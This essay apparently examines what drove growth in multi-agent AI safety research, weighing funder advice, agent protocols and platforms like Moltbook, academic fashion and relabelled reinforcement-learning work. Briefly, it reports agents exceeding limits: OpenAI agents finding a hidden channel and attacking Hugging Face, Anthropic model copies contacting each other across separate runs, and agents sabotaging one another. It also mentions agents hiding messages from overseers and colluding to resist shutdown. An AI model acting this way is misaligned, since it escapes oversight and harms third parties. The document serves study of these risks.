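The Foresight Institute, another non-profit that funds safety research, had made safe multi-agent AI one of its grant areas by mid-2025. It was asking for ways to prevent collusion, deception and exploitation when agents make agreements. Its past projects include tests of whether AI agents can hide messages to each other from an overseer. Its past grant recipients include the Cooperative AI Foundation, another advocate of this research.

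Elsewhere the subject came in under broader headings. The AI Safety Fund, which is linked to an industry body of leading AI companies, called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. None of these headings mentions interaction between agents. Yet among the 11 recipients of more than $5 million in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* is the Institute for Decentralized AI, with a project on oversight of multi-agent networks. In this case the applicant seems to have brought the subject to the funder. (The same institute is home to the Scaling Trust project on automatic protocol design.)

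The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects, each with up to £200,000 from the British government. The programme funds work to protect financial markets, healthcare, transport and other systems in which organisations are deploying AI. That aim overlaps with multi-agent safety when the danger comes from many AI systems acting at once. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, planned to spend $40 million on 21 topics in technical safety through a single call that closed in April 2025. That is four times the budget of the joint multi-agent call.

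### What happened to the forecast

By June 2026 Google DeepMind, one of the three companies in the IAPS analysis, was helping to pay for research that the analysts had expected companies to neglect. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) also pointed to the company's own work, including a 2025 framework for understanding interactions among agents and the later *AI Agent Traps*, on how a hostile environment can exploit an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* has a safety term in its title, so a repeat of the IAPS search would probably find it. Anthropic ran Project Deal, the market in which agents haggled on its employees' behalf.

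The forecast looks too pessimistic in at least one respect, because Google DeepMind became more willing to treat interaction publicly as a safety problem and to spend money on it. But Delaney and colleagues had singled out Google DeepMind as the company already doing relevant work, so its later papers are weak evidence that companies in general acquired new incentives. It would be stronger evidence if companies without a long-standing multi-agent team started to publish regularly on failures between their agents and competitors' agents. Project Deal doesn't quite qualify, since Anthropic built every agent in the market.

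The joint call may even support the forecast. Google DeepMind is paying academics and independent researchers because, it says, "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." A company that expected to keep the benefits of the research to itself would have more reason to do it in-house. Nearly two years after the IAPS analysis, Google DeepMind also said that most safety evaluations still look at models in isolation.

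The forecast was also conditional. Delaney and colleagues thought progress would be slow if outsiders did not step in. Outsiders did step in, with grants, fellowships and Scaling Trust, so nobody has observed how fast progress would have been without them. If the advice helped persuade Google DeepMind or its partners, part of the forecast failed because people acted on it.

Advice could have reached Google DeepMind through four of its staff who hold roles at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel are trustees, and Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes are advisers. But all four helped write the 2020 research agenda for cooperative AI, and Google DeepMind's researchers may have persuaded the Foundation at least as much as it persuaded them. The company also has a commercial reason to care about the subject, since it is part of a group that sells agents. The forecast's partial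 failure is therefore little help in judging how much credit advisers deserve.

### How advice could work without grants

The direct grants were modest, so published advice deserves much of the credit only if it changed what researchers did even when it brought no money. It could plausibly have done this in several ways.

Published advice gave researchers a shared vocabulary. Before 2024, they used several names for these problems. The 2020 agenda for "cooperative AI" covered cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people with AI's help, which is a much wider subject than harm from interacting agents. A security researcher who studies attacks that spread from one agent to another might never have looked there. With a common label and a short list of failures, that researcher can find a game theorist's paper on the same problem, and a workshop can invite both.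 The vocabulary spread to the 2026 call, whose partners list collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and multi-agent security when describing the Foundation's report. Much of their own list of topics is similar. It's less clear how many of the researchers who use these terms have also changed their work.

Advice can also make a subject respectable. A doctoral student who proposes to study collusion among chatbots has to convince a supervisor that reviewers will take it seriously, and a report from a foundation whose trustees include Microsoft's chief scientific officer may help. O'Brien and colleagues expected recognition to have some effect by itself. They worried that newcomers and funders would follow the most visible laboratories if nobody ranked the priorities, and suggested that governments publish lists of research gaps to attract money from others. Their survey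 measured opinions about research areas, not what anyone did after reading the results, so it cannot show that this works.

The Foundation's advice to policymakers could also increase research, though more slowly, even if no researcher read its report. According to Tilli, the Foundation took part in the consultation on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act and argued for including multi-agent risks. If regulators required companies to assess these risks, companies would have a reason to pay for the research that the IAPS analysts had found missing.

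The best evidence for influence without large grants comes from contests, where someone has already chosen the problem, built the environment and decided how to score the answers. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $134,175 for the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The organisers wrote new scenarios to test whether learning agents could bargain, coordinate and keep commitments with unfamiliar partners. They received 672 submissions from 117 teams, which cost the Foundation about $1,150 a team. The prizes came to $10,000, about $85 for each team that entered, so few people can have taken part for the money. A second contest, Concordia, drew 878 submissions from 197 participants in 2024.

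These numbers show that a well-prepared problem can attract a lot of effort for little money, but they don't show that the effort was new. Melting Pot was already a standard set of tests in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many entrants may have brought methods they were developing anyway. A contest entry is also a much smaller contribution than a research paper.

The questions in the 2026 call could have much the same effect on people who never receive a grant. Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask, for example, how to test whether a group of agents will cooperate to resist being shut down, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces that each pass an agent's safety filter. They cite existing papers on both. A researcher looking for a topic could start from either question, and would probably cite the call's sources without mentioning the call. This kind of influence is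 almost impossible to find by searching acknowledgements.

### The Foundation's own caution

The Cooperative AI Foundation has been careful about its claims. Tilli wrote in March 2025 that the Foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable effect and that many of the projects it had funded were unfinished. For these reasons, Tilli said, its impact report dealt mostly with activities and why they were expected to help. Tilli did see "many early indications" of promise, including that 74% of those at the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. The question was reasonable, but people who had just enjoyed a free event on a subject they already liked were likely to say yes.

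The doctoral fellowships could be stronger evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* announces a third round, open until 20 December 2026, with $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and no money for tuition or living costs. The change in terms matters because paying a student's living costs may decide whether they can do a doctorate on the subject at all. A travel and computing budget is more likely to go to someone who already has a place and a topic, and to help them do more experiments or meet collaborators sooner.

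In the first round, 134 of the 150 applicants did not get a fellowship. Some of their proposals must have been about as good as the weakest successful ones. If most of these near-miss applicants went on to publish on interacting agents anyway, the fellowships probably changed little about who entered the field. If they mostly moved to other subjects while the fellows stayed, the Foundation would have a rough estimate of N0 for at least one of its programmes. The groups would be small, and some unsuccessful applicants may have found similar funding elsewhere. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence of the effect of funding than a survey of people who attended an event, and the Foundation already has the list of names.

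## The case that commercial products and academic fashion led the growth

On the commercial explanation, most of the growth would have happened even if no charity had asked for the research, because researchers had other good reasons to study interacting agents in 2025. Companies had begun to sell agents and to publish standards for connecting them. A research group with a modest budget could rent several capable models, set them to work together and record what went wrong. Some failures made the news, and banks and software firms stood to lose money if more occurred.

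Academic fashion is a separate explanation. Researchers also choose subjects because conferences open workshops on them, reviewers recognise them and other papers cite them. A subject can grow this way even if nobody uses the technology. Research on software agents has had two earlier booms that led to little use on the open web.

### The products and their dates

LLM agents became widely known in spring 2023 through AutoGPT, an open-source program that set its own sub-goals and called tools to reach them. Developers who wanted an agent to use a calendar or a database then had to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and tool. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) offered a common standard, MCP, for these connections. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, a history of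 attempts to connect agents, that connecting M models to N tools used to take up to M × N connectors, but needs only M + N if every model and tool supports MCP. For 5 models and 40 tools, that means 45 connectors instead of 200.

MCP connects an agent to its tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card and sends the first a task, and the first reports as the task moves from submitted to in progress to completed. The two agents can come from different companies and don't need to share memory. Researchers interested in multi-principal problems now had a published specification to examine and code to run.

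Payment companies soon gave agents ways to spend money. Mastercard introduced a service for agents in the same month as A2A, and Stripe, OpenAI and Visa followed in the autumn. Visa's protocol ties payment credentials to a particular agent, and Visa's network enforces the agent's spending limits.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | AutoGPT appears |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases Computer Use, which lets a model operate a computer by mouse and keyboard |
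| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| January 2025 | OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
| March and April 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft start open-source kits for building agents |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A; Mastercard introduces Agent Pay |
| September 2025 | Stripe and OpenAI announce the Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| October 2025 | Visa announces the Trusted Agent Protocol |
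| December 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral home for agent standards |
| January 2026 | Moltbook, a social network for agents, opens |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0; Meta buys Moltbook |
| August 2026 | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation |

(Petrova and colleagues date version 1.0 of A2A to January 2026. The table follows the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which gives March.)

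A2A came too late to have started the rise in arXiv's cs.MA category, which was under way by March 2025. It could still have helped sustain that rise.

### How many people built agents

Public code is a better guide than market forecasts to what people had built by a given date. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, July 2026) examined 15 open-source frameworks, which are kits of ready-made code for building agents. By March 2026, 12,594 people had contributed code to at least one of them.

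They trust this number more than the usual measure of popularity, the "stars" that people give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, but interest dropped within months, perhaps partly because the program often got stuck in loops that used up its users' paid credit. AutoGPT has about 9 contributors for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain, a more general kit. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 17% of AutoGPT's stars and 28% of those of another framework, Langflow, as anomalous. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in a sudden burst. Real enthusiasm can also produce bursts, so the flags don't prove that anyone bought stars.

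Eight of the 15 frameworks date from 2022 or 2023, so researchers had free tools for building groups of agents more than a year before the number of papers rose sharply. A shortage of tools therefore cannot explain the delay. The models of 2023 may have been too unreliable for long tasks, as AutoGPT's loops suggest, or research groups may have needed the time to learn the tools and write up results.

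Most of this activity concerned agents in general. Zhang and colleagues list four frameworks mainly for multi-agent work: MetaGPT, AutoGen, CrewAI and AgentScope. Together they had at most 1,916 contributors, about 15% of the total. The sample also over-represents projects that lasted, and far more people use a framework than contribute to it.

The figures for the protocols are larger but harder to interpret. A year after MCP's launch, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits and 10,000 active servers. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the download figure doesn't show how many users there are. An MCP server is usually a tool that an agent can call, such as a database, rather than another agent.

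The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports that the number of organisations supporting A2A tripled in a year, but an organisation can support a standard without using it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives an example of actual use. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside other companies' apps, and the messaging service WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that they can place calls and send messages. Both companies' agents act for the same phone user, however, so the arrangement is only partly multi-principal. Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connect even their own agents by design, which suggests that such cases were still unusual.

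### Cheap models and a social network for agents

Commercial models made experiments cheaper and easier to run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a researcher usually trains agents from scratch, which takes skill and computing time. An LLM can already negotiate and plan in English without further training, and companies sell access by the request. Hammond and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the emergency vehicle experiment in the Cooperative AI Foundation's risk report, so even that report depended partly on a commercial product.

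The clearest case of a product leading to research is Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post and humans may watch. It opened in late January 2026. By 2 February the site was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of its network structure that came out the same month. At least five other papers on Moltbook also appeared in February:

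- Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms.
- *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) presents the site as the largest lasting public society of agents so far.
- *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents' posting was social in any meaningful sense.
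- *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) treats the site as a place where agents learn from one another.
- *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) analyses what the agents discussed, and already cites four earlier studies of the site's safety.

No funder could have brought this about so quickly. The partners in the joint multi-agent call of June 2026 gave themselves until autumn just to choose among applications. The data were also easy to collect. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting et al. (2026) used an AI agent to collect posts through the site's official interface, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a public archive of Moltbook that other researchers had put online.

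Some of the work was about harm. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) studied 44,000 posts and classed 27% of them as harmful, with more risk in discussions of governance. *When Agents Talk* (June 2026) sorts malicious activity on the site into 74 classes and profiles two spam campaigns. Its survey of earlier papers suggests that most had looked at network structure, topics and general behaviour.

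The agents on Moltbook belong to many different people, so these papers study multi-principal systems rather than the single-principal teams that companies run. An open platform evidently can attract such work without a grant.

It is less certain how much Moltbook can reveal about interaction between agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* summarises one study that found the exchanges shallow and another that found far less back-and-forth than on human platforms. A security write-up cited in *Form Without Function* (2026) calls Moltbook a network "any human can control", which raises doubts about how much of the behaviour came from the agents. Without Moltbook, the same researchers might have written about other agents, so the site's effect on the total number of papers is probably smaller than the number of papers about it.

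### Failures in working systems

The everyday use of agents also changed the questions researchers asked. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 1*, Meiklejohn (2026) divides the literature on teams of LLMs into two rough waves. In 2023 researchers mostly asked whether several models could coordinate at all, and usually tested a new arrangement of agents on a benchmark. From 2025, with such teams running in production, they began to ask why the teams failed. The best example is a March 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who annotated 1,600 records of teams at work in seven popular frameworks. Each framework failed on between 41% and 87% of its tasks. The most common problems included repeating a step and failing to recognize when to stop.

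Commercial competition sharpened the second question. In 2024, developers released coding agents that mostly worked alone with well-designed tools. One of them, SWE-agent, gained 10.7 percentage points on a standard programming test from a better interface, using the same model. Anyone who proposed a team of agents for such work then had to show that the team outperformed one agent with good tools.

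Meiklejohn warns that the waves are an aid to readers, not a historical claim, and several lines of work fit neither wave. But the pattern is what the commercial explanation predicts, since work on failures began with teams of agents serving a single principal, which were already in use. Many of these papers are about reliability, and an agent that repeats a step wastes money without necessarily harming anyone. Counting them as multi-agent safety research would make products look like a larger cause of the field's growth.

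More alarming failures came in 2026. In August, OpenAI researchers reported that during tests of their hacking ability, a group of the company's agents had found an unplanned way to exchange messages and had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some of the agents justified continuing by pointing out that others were doing the same. That week, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of an Anthropic model had made contact with each other across test runs that should have been separate.

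Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sets out the research questions that followed. One is whether a group can be unsafe when each member seems safe by itself. Another is how likely other copies of a model are to go wrong when one does, given that they share their training and often their surroundings. Researchers also want to know how readily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group gives it. This third question comes directly from product development. Companies train models to serve as sub-agents under a coordinator to take on larger jobs, and OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another.

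Anderson also reports an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on the same code were told to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop each other, and some resorted to sabotage. A customer could easily give two agents incompatible instructions by mistake, so the company has an obvious commercial reason to study this.

These incidents are weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than they first appear. They happened in tests, not while customers were using the products, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the runs. They also came too late to have caused any of the growth in 2025. Researchers had anticipated them. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points to warnings in the Foundation's own risk report and in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025). The Foundation benefits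 from this reading, but both documents came out more than a year before the incidents. The incidents made existing questions more urgent and gave researchers real records to examine.

Schroeder de Witt's agenda shows that products can influence research before they are common. Schroeder de Witt opens with agents that trade, schedule meetings and book travel, and predicts that such agents "will soon interact" across the internet. Yet he dates the field of multi-agent security to a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, a year before MCP. Attendees had seen what LLMs could do and could guess what companies would sell next.

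### Customers who wanted security

A bank that lets a supplier's agent place orders needs to know that the agent belongs to the supplier. Version 1.0 of A2A therefore added signed agent cards, which let one agent check cryptographically who issued another's card. The November 2025 revision of MCP added a standard system for logging in and granting permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members in February, including JPMorgan Chase and American Express, and reported that it had ten projects by October. Boysel (2026) tracks 116 leading open-source agent projects for the Linux Foundation and sorts them into five groups, one of which is operations and safety.

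Companies did some work on safety between different companies' agents, because customers would otherwise have been reluctant to connect theirs. This counts against a simple version of the forecast by Delaney and colleagues, who expected companies to neglect the problem. Most of the work dealt with identity and permission. A signed card can prove which company an agent belongs to, but two agents with valid cards can still fix prices. Petrova and colleagues observe that neither protocol has built-in ways of handling trust, pricing or accountability.

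Much of the security work also consists of specifications and code, which add little to a count of papers. So customers may have paid for a good deal of multi-agent safety work that the growth in published research doesn't reflect.

### "Agentic AI" in the publication record

Petrova and colleagues provide the best numbers on academic fashion. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, for phrases from three periods of agent research, and divided each year's matches by the total number of computer science works. The first phrase refers to standard languages for messages between agents, in which every message has a type, such as a request or a proposal. The second refers to online services with descriptions that software agents can read. The last column shows how much the peak varies with the choice of search terms.

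| Search phrase | Period | Works per 100,000 | Peak across three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 2003 (peak) | 43.6 | 29.2 to 43.6 |
| "semantic web service" | 2008 (peak) | 142.5 | 84.9 to 161.8 |
| "agentic AI" | 2025 | 272.7 | – |
| "agentic AI" | January to May 2026 | 806.6 | 679.7 to 1,444.0 |

By early 2026, about one in 124 computer science works matched "agentic AI". That share had tripled since 2025 and was nearly six times the peak share for semantic web services. Few technologies change enough in a few months to justify such an increase on their own, so the increase looks like good evidence of fashion.

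OpenAlex is missing many conference papers from before 2002. Its total for computer science nearly doubles between 2001 and 2002, from 154,000 to 294,000, because its coverage improved. Shares for earlier years are therefore too high, and without a correction agent communication languages would seem to peak in 1999. The 2026 share is meaningful because its matches and total cover the same five months, but the full-year share could differ. Petrova and colleagues left out multi-agent reinforcement learning, which they consider a separate literature.

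The choice of search phrase matters most. "Agentic AI" came into wide use only in late 2023, so a search for it misses many earlier papers on the same subject. The number of papers a search finds equals the number on the subject multiplied by the share that use the phrase, so the count can grow even if the research doesn't. Suppose researchers write 1,000 papers on agents every year, and the share that use "agentic AI" rises from 2% to 60%. The number of papers found each year would rise thirtyfold, from 20 to 600.

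Petrova and colleagues tried to allow for this with two more searches, one for "LLM agent" and one for works that contain both "autonomous agent" and "LLM". Both show the same steep rise, so research on LLM agents did grow fast, and a change of label cannot be the whole explanation. But these phrases are also new, so the searches cannot identify researchers who studied negotiating software in 2015 and now study negotiating LLMs. They measure the arrival of LLMs in research on agents, which is a larger change than the growth of that research.

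In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) calls "agentic AI" a buzzword for what researchers have long called agents and multi-agent systems. Botti belongs to that older community and has a stake in its recognition, but the history is easy to check. Specialists held separate conferences on agents in the 1990s and merged them into AAMAS in 2002. They had also worked for years on automated negotiation, reputation and trust between agents. A search for "agentic AI" would miss nearly all of that work.

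### What the earlier booms suggest

The two earlier booms peaked without much commercial use. Agents that followed the 1990s message standards worked in laboratories and inside some companies, but they were poorly suited to the open web. The web is built on short, simple requests, while these agents held long, structured conversations and relied on special software to find one another. Developers who linked agents from different groups in experiments still had to make extra agreements before the agents could work together.

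The semantic web failed mainly for economic reasons. Its supporters wanted website owners to label their content so that agents could reason about it, but labelling was expensive and earned the owners nothing. In 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, who had proposed the idea, acknowledged with colleagues that it remained largely unrealised. The share of papers on semantic web services peaked in 2008. Researchers continued the work after its promise had faded because they had students halfway through doctorates, projects with years to run and conferences that called for papers on the subject.

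This is the strongest evidence that research on agents can grow without products. But some of the earlier growth may have come from public funding rather than fashion. The American defence research agency launched an effort around 1990 to let different systems share knowledge, and Europe ran a large programme on agreements between software agents in the late 2000s.

The comparison also has limits, because people use the products of this boom. Coding agents do paid work, and Huawei's assistant runs on people's phones. If the share of papers on agents falls in a few years while use keeps rising, that would suggest fashion drove much of the present growth. A fall in both would be harder to interpret.

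Fashion could account for much of the research on Moltbook too. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* mentions the public excitement, including talk of a "liftoff" moment for AI agents, as background to its question. Researchers who study a widely discussed site can expect readers and citations, especially if they are among the first to publish.

### Workshops and conferences

A workshop gives researchers a deadline, an audience and a line on their CVs. *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, a one-day workshop in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, listed 97 papers. Its organisers' description presented multi-agent systems as a promising route to artificial general intelligence and did not mention safety. Companies sponsored some of the sessions, which helped make the subject visible in an academic setting.

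Six of the 97 titles are plainly about harm from interacting agents, including two on collusion and one on security risks. Another five arguably qualify, such as a paper on how debates between models go wrong, which puts the share of the programme between 6% and 11%. Researchers interested in safety had somewhere to present their work because a much larger group wanted to make agents more capable. The workshop had company sponsors, and it also included an invited talk on safety and reasoning by Natasha Jaques, who has received a grant from a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

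Conference papers on agents were already increasing before this. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of research on agents that write software, found no studies from 2022, 11 from 2023 and 42 from 2024. Conference papers rose from seven to 29 between 2023 and 2024, and journal articles from four to 11. Conferences publish faster than journals, so they would lead in any fast-moving subject, whether or not it was fashionable. Most of this growth also came before Anthropic released MCP, five weeks before the end of 2024, so the models and frameworks of 2023 are more plausible commercial causes.

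Little evidence separates fashion from usefulness. Reviewers' scores could help show whether papers on agents were more likely to be accepted than papers of similar quality on other subjects. If they were, authors would have a reason to switch that had nothing to do with products. No such comparison seems to exist for multi-agent safety. It would be easier to calculate the ratio of safety papers to "LLM agent" papers in OpenAlex. A rising ratio would suggest that fashion was not the only cause.

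### Why deployment may not draw research to its risks

Widespread use of a technology does not guarantee research on its harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five large AI companies or six American universities. It classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. It also searched all the titles and abstracts for areas where products already in use carry high risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with any of these areas, with joint papers divided according to where their authors worked.

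Millions of people were using chatbots by then, and some had sued over the results. If that did not draw many researchers to the risks, the spread of agents might not either. Strauss and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of research. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product risks lawsuits and regulation, and outside researchers cannot see the company's records. They also think that concern about existential risk steered company research towards models and away from how people use them. If they are right, ideas about which risks matter can shape research even inside a company with products to sell, which supports the case that funders' advice led the growth.

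The percentages are probably somewhat low. The search terms for medicine, for example, were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the study would miss a paper on diagnosis that used none of them. It also covers only 11 institutions and has no separate figure for multi-agent work. It ends in March 2025, before A2A and most of that year's growth. Strauss and colleagues run a project that campaigns for access to companies' data, and their findings support that cause, though they describe their method in enough detail for others to check.

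Research on a topic can also grow quickly while its share stays small. If research on agents triples and the share about risks in use stays at 4%, the number of papers on those risks also triples. The study is therefore better evidence about which problems products lead researchers to neglect than about whether products increase the total number of papers.

Moltbook may have attracted so many papers, when most deployed agents did not, because its posts were public and anyone could collect them. Two companies' purchasing agents may pose a greater risk to third parties, but outsiders cannot download their messages. Products seem to draw researchers to whatever is visible and easy to study, which may not be where the danger is greatest.

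The companies can see more, but by late August 2026 they had published few tests of agents in groups. Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the documents in which companies report how they evaluated a new model. Anderson found only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests for a single Anthropic model.

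## How much of the growth is older multi-agent learning under a new name

A sceptic could argue that many researchers carried on as before after 2024, whereas the funding and product explanations both assume that they did something new. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) had laboratories, conferences and unsolved problems long before companies sold LLM agents. Once "safety" work attracted money and attention, MARL researchers had a reason to use the word. If this relabelling accounts for much of the growth, funders and companies deserve less credit for it.

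The complaint lumps together several kinds of paper, though, and only some of them make the growth an illusion.

### New introduction, new question, new system

Imagine a researcher who in 2019 published a way for warehouse robots to share charging points without blocking one another. In 2025 she could write any of these papers:

- A new introduction. She improves the charging method, tests it in the same simulated warehouse, and adds two opening paragraphs on the dangers of interacting AI agents.
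- A new question. She uses what she knows about learning agents to find out whether rival shops' pricing agents drift into fixing prices, and how a regulator could tell.
- A new system. She tries her charging method on LLM agents from different companies that compete for the same restaurant tables.

If a researcher changes only the introduction of a multi-agent learning paper to present it as safety research, that is relabelling. She would have done the research anyway, so the count of safety papers rises by one without anyone learning more about safety. A paper on price-fixing by AI agents isn't relabelling, even if she dropped a robotics paper to write it, because the research itself is about harm.

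The restaurant paper is harder to judge. Her method is old, but nobody knows in advance whether it will work on agents that negotiate in prose and may ignore a rule. If the result was uncertain and a failure would hurt someone, the paper is new safety research. If she records only how quickly the agents finish their bookings, and could have used any other software just as well, the paper is close to relabelling.

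### A test

Three questions sort most papers:

1. Do the authors name a harm?
2. Do they measure that harm, or only something else, such as speed or accuracy?
3. Would they have written the same paper without the safety framing?

Nobody can observe the answer to the last question, but a workable substitute is to remove every sentence about safety from a paper and check whether the experiments still make sense. A paper counts as relabelled if its authors name a harm but do not measure it, and the paper loses nothing essential without those sentences. If authors never present their work as safety research, it does not count as relabelled, even if later readers call it safety research.

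Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, shows how an old method can pass. Badhe simulates lawsuits in which a plaintiff agent and a defendant agent choose among procedural moves, such as demanding documents or asking for sanctions, and a simulated judge rules on them. One of the four kinds of agent learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that predates LLM agents. But Badhe wants to know how AI systems could exploit weaknesses in legal procedure, and scores the agents partly on how much they do so. Without the concern about harm, there would be no reason to compute that score. (One agent could exploit the rules against a human opponent too, so only part of the problem comes from interaction between agents.)

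Position papers measure nothing, so the test for them is whether the argument remains once safety is removed. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating responsibility as a matter of aligning each agent separately, and it would have no argument without safety. A different problem is that it updates a paper the same group posted in February 2025, so the same work has two entries on arXiv.

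The test also depends on researchers honestly reporting what they set out to do. A researcher who knows that funders want a stated harm and a measurement can add one small experiment to an otherwise finished paper. Comparing the paper with the same group's pre-2024 work would catch some of these cases.

### What "safe" means in the older field

Researchers in control engineering and MARL used the word "safe" long before 2024, usually in a narrow sense. They choose a set S of acceptable states, and call a system safe if it starts in S and never leaves:

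x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Here x(t) is the state of the whole system at time t. For a group of vehicles, S might contain every arrangement in which no two are closer than one metre and none touches a wall. In another common version, used in safe reinforcement learning, the agents collect as much reward as they can while keeping the expected value of some quantity, such as energy use, below a limit.

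*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) uses the first sense. It presents a method for preventing vehicles from ever colliding when they plan their own routes and can communicate only over a short distance. The method limits how far ahead a vehicle may plan based on how far it can communicate. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose vehicles can communicate within 10 metres and must stay at least 1 metre apart. If each keeps its planned path within 4.5 metres of its current position, two vehicles that are out of contact can come no closer than 10 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 1 metre. Vehicles within range can exchange plans and adjust. The paper tests its method, which is much more general than this example, in simulations of up to 128 vehicles.

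*R3R* is not relabelled work. It was about collision avoidance from the start, and control engineers would have used the same word for it in 2015. Its topic fits the definition of multi-agent safety used here, since two vehicles can collide when neither is faulty alone, and Delaney and colleagues give colliding self-driving cars as an example of a cooperation failure. But counting the paper as part of the growth in AI safety is the reader's mistake.

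The set-constraint approach also leaves out much of what makes multi-principal problems difficult. Someone has to define S beforehand, which is easy for a minimum distance but much harder for collusion, because each price in a cartel may be legal if a shop arrived at it independently. In the invented example, every vehicle must also obey the planning rule. If another company's vehicle plans 6 metres ahead instead of 4.5, the guaranteed gap disappears.

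"Robust" and "trustworthy" raise a similar difficulty. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on how well teams of learning agents cope with problems such as noise in what they observe. Teams that withstood noise in every member's actions could still fail when a single member's observations were noisy. This is useful to anyone deploying such a team, but the study measures losses in the team's own performance, and removing the word "trustworthy" wouldn't change it. It belongs to a long tradition of making learned policies reliable, so the growth in safety research isn't needed to explain it.

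### Fifty titles from October 2025

If relabelled multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) were common, it should show up among papers posted as research on multiagent systems. The first page of arXiv's listing for the cs.MA category, *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025), has 50 titles. The table sorts them by title and subject tags, with a closer look at six that were unclear or borderline. It gives a range because another reader might sort some papers differently.

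| Group | Papers | Plausible range | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARL and control | 20 | 12–20 | Mapping a river plume, finding paths for robots |
| LLM-agent engineering | 17 | 13–22 | Financial trading, managing Alzheimer's disease |
| Safety-motivated | 5 | 3–10 | Hidden collusion, spread of stereotypes |
| Other | 8 | 4–17 | Economic simulation, cultural evolution |

The "MARL and control" category includes planning and allocation among agents that are not LLMs. The "Other" category is mostly simulation, along with studies of LLM group behavior that don't build a product or focus on harm.

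A title can obscure whether a paper uses newer or older methods. *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (Herron, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sounds like robot control, but its contribution is a head agent that directs worker agents in ordinary language, with one drone per worker, which makes it LLM-agent engineering. The subtitle of *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (Khalid and Pournaras, 2025) mentions fairness and comfort, which might suggest a concern about harm, but the paper allocates resources with JADE, a Java toolkit for software agents that is more than two decades old. *SimCity* (2025) simulates an urban economy, typically for 180 monthly steps, during which households move in and firms open.

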